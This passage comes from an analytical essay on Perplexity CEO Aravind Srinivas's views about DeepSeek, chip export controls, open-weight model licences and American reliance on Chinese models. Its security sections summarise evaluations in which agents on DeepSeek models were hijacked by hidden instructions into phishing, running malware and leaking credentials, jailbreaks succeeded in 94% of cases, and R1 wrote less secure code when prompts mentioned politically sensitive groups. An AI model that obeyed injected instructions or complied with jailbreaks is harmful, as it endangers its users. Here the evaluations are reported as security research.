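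Huawei mainly helped DeepSeek run its models, and it had not yet delivered enough chips even for that. DeepSeek expected to cut V4-Pro's price once Huawei shipped large numbers of its new Ascend 950 systems in the second half of 2026. This supports both halves of Srinivas's verdict, since the chip shortage was holding DeepSeek back and giving Huawei a major customer to design for.

Srinivas put the chance of another efficiency shock like DeepSeek's at 20 to 30%, and thought it would leave American data centres overbuilt. That would require efficiency to improve faster than demand grows. Nvidia's share price mostly recovered within weeks of the first shock, and by April 2026 the leading American labs were rationing use. Srinivas evidently thought continued growth more likely, because in the same episode he predicted that the memory-chip maker Micron could become more valuable than Meta. A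 glut of data centres would hurt their owners but make computing cheaper for companies that rent it, including Perplexity.

### How far behind the open models are

His figure of 12 months was already high in June. *DeepSeek-V4* put DeepSeek's own model about three to six months behind the best closed models in reasoning. In July, after new releases from the Chinese companies Moonshot AI and Alibaba, Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the American lead seemed to have shrunk from months to weeks.

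Later measurements fall between those extremes. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, October 2026).

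General benchmarks may make open models look closer to closed ones than they are on difficult work. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* claims to match closed models on most benchmarks, but acknowledges that it trails much larger models on scientific tasks that need expert knowledge. These comparisons also exclude any models the American labs have not released. Srinivas may have had a harder standard in mind than Raschka's, but all of these measured gaps are shorter than a year.

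Raschka's figures are also evidence against the claim that export controls are the only reason for the gap. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind, twice as far behind as Kimi, even though Amazon can buy any chip it wants. Open models trail partly because the strongest American labs keep their best models closed. Srinivas treated the gap between open and closed models as if it were the gap between China and the United States.

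The controls may still have had an effect. Without them, Chinese labs might have caught up completely or moved ahead. But any lead the controls produced was much shorter by December than the one he described.

### The chip rules in late 2026

American policy loosened in some ways after DeepSeek's breakthrough. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Until then, its default had been to refuse licences to sell advanced AI chips to China. According to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, the agency now decides case by case on some of them, including Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The H200 is essentially an H100 with larger and faster memory, so selling it to China weakens the restrictions on high-bandwidth memory. RAND had made the same objection to the much weaker H20.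 In recent months the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

At the same time the government made it harder for Chinese companies to get computing power abroad. In May the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed a requirement dating from November 2023: exporters need a licence to supply chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the branch receiving them is elsewhere. But Chinese companies could still rent time on chips they could not legally buy, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains.

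The Commerce Department announced a rule to curb such rentals on 16 November 2026, almost two years after Brookings had pointed out the weakness. The rule requires data centres and chip exporters to check whether anyone in an arms-embargoed country, including China, owns or controls their customers. According to Johnson, it also requires new licences for sales of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees an unusually high risk that buyers will divert the chips. The rule took effect on 19 November, as reported in EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026), and companies with sales under way have 90 days to obtain the licences.

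### Building instead of blocking

On 20VC Srinivas also said that to compete, America should build physical infrastructure, counter what he called false claims about data centres, and stop predicting mass job losses. The episode's notes list power as the biggest bottleneck for AI over the next decade. If he is right, local opposition to power lines and data centres could slow American labs more than any Chinese rival does, and frightening people about their jobs would increase that opposition.

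Amodei had already argued that building alone would not be enough. He assumed American companies would acquire millions of chips, so the size of their lead would depend on whether China could do the same. He agreed that American labs had to build better models, but saw no reason to give China an advantage in the meantime. A government can approve power stations and restrict chip exports at the same time. Srinivas now credits the controls with the short-term lead, so he has less reason to disagree than he had in 2025.

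His advice on jobs is harder to defend because he tells people in the industry what to say without settling whether the predictions are true. Companies should answer wrong predictions with evidence. Keeping quiet about correct ones might help a company win permission for a data centre, but it would give workers and governments less time to prepare.

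## Running Chinese open models and depending on them

While Srinivas was urging American companies to build better models, Perplexity began offering a Chinese one. From late January 2025, subscribers to its paid Pro plan could use R1. Perplexity soon raised the limit on each subscriber's R1 queries from 10 to 25, according to MSPoweruser's *You can now try uncensored DeepSeek R1 via Perplexity*. Srinivas was delighted with the combination of R1 and web search, especially with seeing the model "think out loud" as it went through its sources. But some users feared that the Chinese government would get their questions or control the answers.

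### Where the data goes

Srinivas had assured them that "None of your data goes to China" because Perplexity ran R1 in America and Europe. Questions typed into DeepSeek's own app go to DeepSeek, whose privacy policy, Business Today reported, allowed it to keep users' input and uploaded files on servers in China. Questions typed into Perplexity go to a copy of R1 on hardware that Perplexity owns or rents. The model cannot send data to DeepSeek or anywhere else unless its operator connects it to software that does so.

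His answer was technically sound, because open weights made it possible to keep the data away from DeepSeek. But users could not see which servers handled their questions, so they still had to trust Perplexity to keep their data away from DeepSeek.

Before R1 came out, Srinivas told Bosa that Perplexity was beginning to use V3. He mentioned both DeepSeek's API, a paid service that sends each request to DeepSeek, and the weights, which Perplexity could host itself. He did not say which one Perplexity was using, so it is unclear whether any users' questions went to DeepSeek in those weeks. His later assurance described how Perplexity was running DeepSeek's models by the end of January.

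### What the model refuses to say

Self-hosting a DeepSeek model, in any country, bypasses any filters DeepSeek adds to its app but does not remove any behavior trained into the weights.

Srinivas posted a screenshot of an uncensored answer to show that Perplexity's R1 was not censored. But The Register, a technology news site, had downloaded several versions of R1 and reported, in a passage that Search Engine Journal quoted, that the model refused to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre and tried to change the subject. Both accounts may be accurate, because Perplexity gives the model web pages and instructions that may lead it to answer questions it would otherwise refuse. Still, a single screenshot is weak evidence, and Perplexity probably would not have later retrained R1 and published the result as R1 1776 if the original had been uncensored.

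The language of the question matters too. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, later tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. The model agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party's talking points when asked in Chinese, much like an updated R1, but with only 7% when asked in English. A company that checks a model only in English could easily miss most of this agreement.

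### Flaws that come with the weights

In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models, including R1 and its May update, R1-0528, with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The largest differences were in security. Some tests involved agents, which are models that use tools such as email or a web browser to carry out tasks. An attacker can try to hijack an agent by hiding instructions in material it reads. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents running on leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

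CAISI also tried jailbreaking, or wording a request to get around a model's safeguards. With a common technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

CAISI was hardly a neutral judge. Its announcement quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates", and one of the American models, GPT-5, was more than two months newer than R1-0528. But it is hard to explain gaps this large by presentation alone. They suggest that DeepSeek put less work into safeguards, but do not show that it sabotaged its models. A company hosting R1 can add filters against malicious requests. Hijacking is harder to prevent, and it especially matters to Perplexity because its product reads web pages that anyone could have written.

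For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the security company CrowdStrike looked for a less obvious flaw. Its researchers ran the full R1 weights themselves so that DeepSeek's app and API couldn't affect the results. They wrote 50 programming tasks and combined each with 121 variations on who the code was for, such as a financial institution based in Tibet. These details had no bearing on the programming. The researchers sent each of the 6,050 prompts five times and had another language model grade the security of the code. On 85 responses that a person had also graded, this model was 91% accurate at spotting vulnerable code.

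Without any such details, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time. When told the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, it did so 27.2% of the time (68 of 250 responses). CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but the increase is 43%, and this is a striking case picked from many combinations. Mentioning Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure.

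R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases. Sometimes it planned a full answer in its reasoning and then replied that it could not help. Since the researchers ran the bare weights, DeepSeek must have trained this behaviour into the model. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had deliberately taught R1 to write insecure code, and suggested that training the model to follow the party line had given it negative associations with certain names, which affected unrelated work.

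Few American companies would mention Falun Gong in a programming request, so the practical danger is narrow. But ordinary programming benchmarks would not reveal the effect the study found. A company that downloads a model has to rely on testing it, because nobody can look for faults in 671 billion parameters by reading them line by line, as programmers can with open-source code.

### Safe to run, dangerous to build on

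Bosa asked Srinivas whether Americans should trust a Chinese model. "You should trust open source," he answered, because a company that runs the weights on its own computers is "in charge of the model". He did not think it mattered, in that sense, whether Meta or a Chinese lab developed the model.

Yet in the same conversation, transcribed by GoTranscript, he said it would be "more dangerous" than China catching up if China had the best open model and "all the American developers are building on that". China would then "own the mindshare, the ecosystem". He believed developers always move to open software once it is as good as closed software, so he expected this to happen quickly unless Americans built a better open model.

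The two halves are compatible because it may be sensible for one company to use the best free model even if the country is worse off when every company does so. Developers adapt their software to the model they use and learn how it behaves, which gives them a reason to choose the same lab's next version. The lab then has influence over what everyone else builds.

His LinkedIn warning fits less well. He wrote that the more censored and false a model's outputs are, the more dangerous it is to use them, either directly or to train other models. If so, it matters who trained the model, even when an American company runs it. Srinivas could reply that whoever controls the weights can retrain them, as Perplexity did. But retraining takes money and expertise, and it corrects only the faults that someone has found. Users should trust the company that has tested and adapted the model. Publishing the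 weights allows a company to do that work but doesn't guarantee that it will.

### Whether the licences could change

Srinivas gave Bosa a more specific reason to worry about dependence: the licences were "very favorable today", but "they can always change the license".

This risk is small for R1 itself. Its MIT licence has no expiry date or clause for withdrawing permission, and thousands of people already have copies. Perplexity could go on using R1 even if DeepSeek put different terms on its next model. But a model from January 2025 soon becomes outdated, and a company that relies on free Chinese models needs the new ones too.

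His prediction came true about 18 months later, though at other labs. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under a slightly modified MIT licence, which required very large products to display the model's name. Its licence for Kimi K3, released in July 2026, went further, as Willison (2026) pointed out. It requires a company that sells access to models as a service to sign a separate agreement if the company and its affiliates take in more than $20 million in any 12 months. Huxiu's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026), a Chinese analysis of the new licences, notes that the threshold counts all of a company's revenue, so a large cloud provider would reach it before earning anything from K3. Moonshot was asking cloud companies for up to 30% of the revenue. Alibaba added a revenue threshold to the licence for its largest model, Qwen3.8-Max, but left a smaller model under a permissive licence.

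K3's licence requires any commercial product with more than $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K3" prominently. Perplexity's annualised revenue of $500 million, or about $42 million a month, is above that threshold. Perplexity also sells developers access to its search models through an API. If that counts as selling models as a service, Perplexity would have to negotiate with Moonshot before using K3 commercially.

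DeepSeek kept the MIT licence for V4-Pro but raised the peak-hour price of its own API by 350%, according to Huxiu. Companies that host the model themselves do not pay that price.

The Chinese government could do more damage by stopping releases altogether than a licence could. In July 2026, Potkin (2026) reported in *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* that officials had met leading technology companies to discuss restricting foreign access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Her sources were three people with knowledge of the talks. Americans could still use the weights they had already downloaded, but they might not get newer models.

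### Meta's open models and OpenAI's proposed ban

Srinivas was counting on Meta, whose Llama models were then the leading American open ones. He predicted that Meta would release an open model better than V3 and said he would not be surprised if the company borrowed some of DeepSeek's methods.

Meta released the first Llama 4 models in April 2025. They were the first Llama models to use a mixture of experts, though that does not show that Meta took the idea from DeepSeek. Meta said that the larger one, Maverick, was comparable to an updated V3 in reasoning and programming, with fewer than half as many active parameters. By Meta's account, Maverick was probably better than the earlier V3 that Srinivas had been discussing. But his forecast was right only in a narrow sense, because DeepSeek had since improved V3 and released R1.

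It failed on open models, which mattered more to his argument. He had said that Meta was "so important" because America needed its own. By August 2026, Fortune (2026) was listing Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 alongside models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and discussing open models separately as a field in which Chinese companies stood out. By December, the best American open model was Amazon's Ergo, not one of Meta's.

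Meta had made much the same case as Srinivas in March 2025, when the White House asked for advice on AI policy. It warned that restricting exports of open models would let Chinese companies such as DeepSeek "set the AI standard on which the world builds". Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* observed that Meta and OpenAI were citing DeepSeek to support policies they had wanted before DeepSeek was well known.

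OpenAI's submission called for restrictions that Srinivas had advised against. Lehane (2025), the company's vice-president for global affairs, compared DeepSeek to Huawei and argued that the Chinese government could force the lab to manipulate its models. He proposed security rules for data centres in US allies and other friendly countries. These rules could ban Chinese equipment, as well as Chinese models "that violate user privacy and create security risks".

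Much of Lehane's case does not apply to self-hosted models. He wrote that DeepSeek's users give up their privacy because Chinese law requires the company to hand over data. That is a good reason to avoid DeepSeek's app, but DeepSeek has no data to hand over when another company runs the weights. DeepSeek also cannot alter a downloaded copy, although it might have built in a flaw before release. Lehane's advice against using DeepSeek's models in critical infrastructure is easier to defend, since testing cannot rule out such a flaw. OpenAI sells models that compete with the free ones, so it stood to gain from a ban.

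OpenAI did not oppose open models in general. Lehane wrote that the world needed both open and closed models. Caixin's *开闭源之争再起* (2026) reported that in July 2026 OpenAI signed a letter supporting open models, which Nvidia's Jensen Huang had organised. Google also signed, but Anthropic declined.

### How dependent American companies have become

By the summer of 2026, developers were moving to Chinese models much as Srinivas had feared. A year earlier, American models had handled about 70% of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. By August 2026 their share had fallen to about 30%, while Chinese models had more than 60%, according to Fortune (2026). Among American companies using the service, the Chinese share reached 58% in mid-July.

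Those figures exaggerate the shift because developers who use OpenRouter are unusually willing to switch models, and because the figures exclude what companies buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. They also understate it because they leave out companies that run Chinese models on their own servers.

Price is the main attraction. Fortune (2026) reported in July that a million output tokens cost $50 from Anthropic's Fable and about $0.87 from DeepSeek's V4-Pro. A lower price per token does not always mean a lower bill, since models use different numbers of tokens for the same task. CAISI's 2025 evaluation found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar results. But with a 57-fold price difference, V4-Pro could use many more output tokens than Fable and still cost less.

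Two House committees began investigating this trend in April 2026, and their Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the results on 20 November. According to the results reported in IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models on which it had spent at least $5,000 each in computing and operating costs. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer anything, so sales figures are a poor measure of how widely Americans use these models.

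The committees agreed with Srinivas about data, saying that running the models in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending users' information directly to China. They also shared his fear of dependence, citing the new licences and Beijing's possible restrictions as signs that relying on a cheap model can become expensive.

Their main comparison was with Huawei, whose cheap equipment spread through American telephone networks until Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) argues that AI models could be harder to deal with, because companies can download them, rename them and build them into other products without disclosing where they came from. This does make the models hard to find, but replacing them should be easier because no equipment has to be physically removed. DoorDash estimated that it would need six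 months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, which is a serious inconvenience but a much smaller one than rebuilding a network.

The committees also warn of a danger that Srinivas did not mention to Bosa, which is that anyone can download open models and control them, including criminals. They cite an American developer's finding that the newest open model from Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) could build complete cyberattack tools on its own, about as well as a model that Anthropic had judged five months earlier to be too dangerous for general release. They say that anyone could remove the Zhipu model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

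Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists the report's 12 recommendations. One is an American programme to build open models, which is close to what Srinivas wanted. The chairmen would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, but a company like Perplexity could keep using them in most of its business. These limits fit the evidence better than a general ban would, because a hidden flaw would do the most harm in the areas they cover.

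Perplexity still uses Chinese models. In July 2026 it previewed a system that operates a computer for its user, built around Z.ai's GLM-5.2. According to NeuronFeed, the system gives most of the work to cheaper models and uses stronger ones only when needed. The Commerce Department had put Z.ai on its Entity List, which restricts American exports to the company but does not bar Americans from using its models.

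Hijacking matters most for products like agents that can operate a computer. Perplexity may have chosen fairly well in this respect, since CAISI found GLM-5.2 potentially more resistant to hijacking than the other Chinese open models it had tested.

Srinivas told CNBC that month that "the model alone is no longer the product". He thought the value lay in the software that chooses a model for each task and connects it to tools. A company with such software can replace a supplier that changes its licence, so depending on any one lab is less risky. It may still depend on China, because in July the five most-used models on OpenRouter were all Chinese. If Perplexity had been forced to give up GLM, the cheapest good replacement would probably have been another Chinese model.
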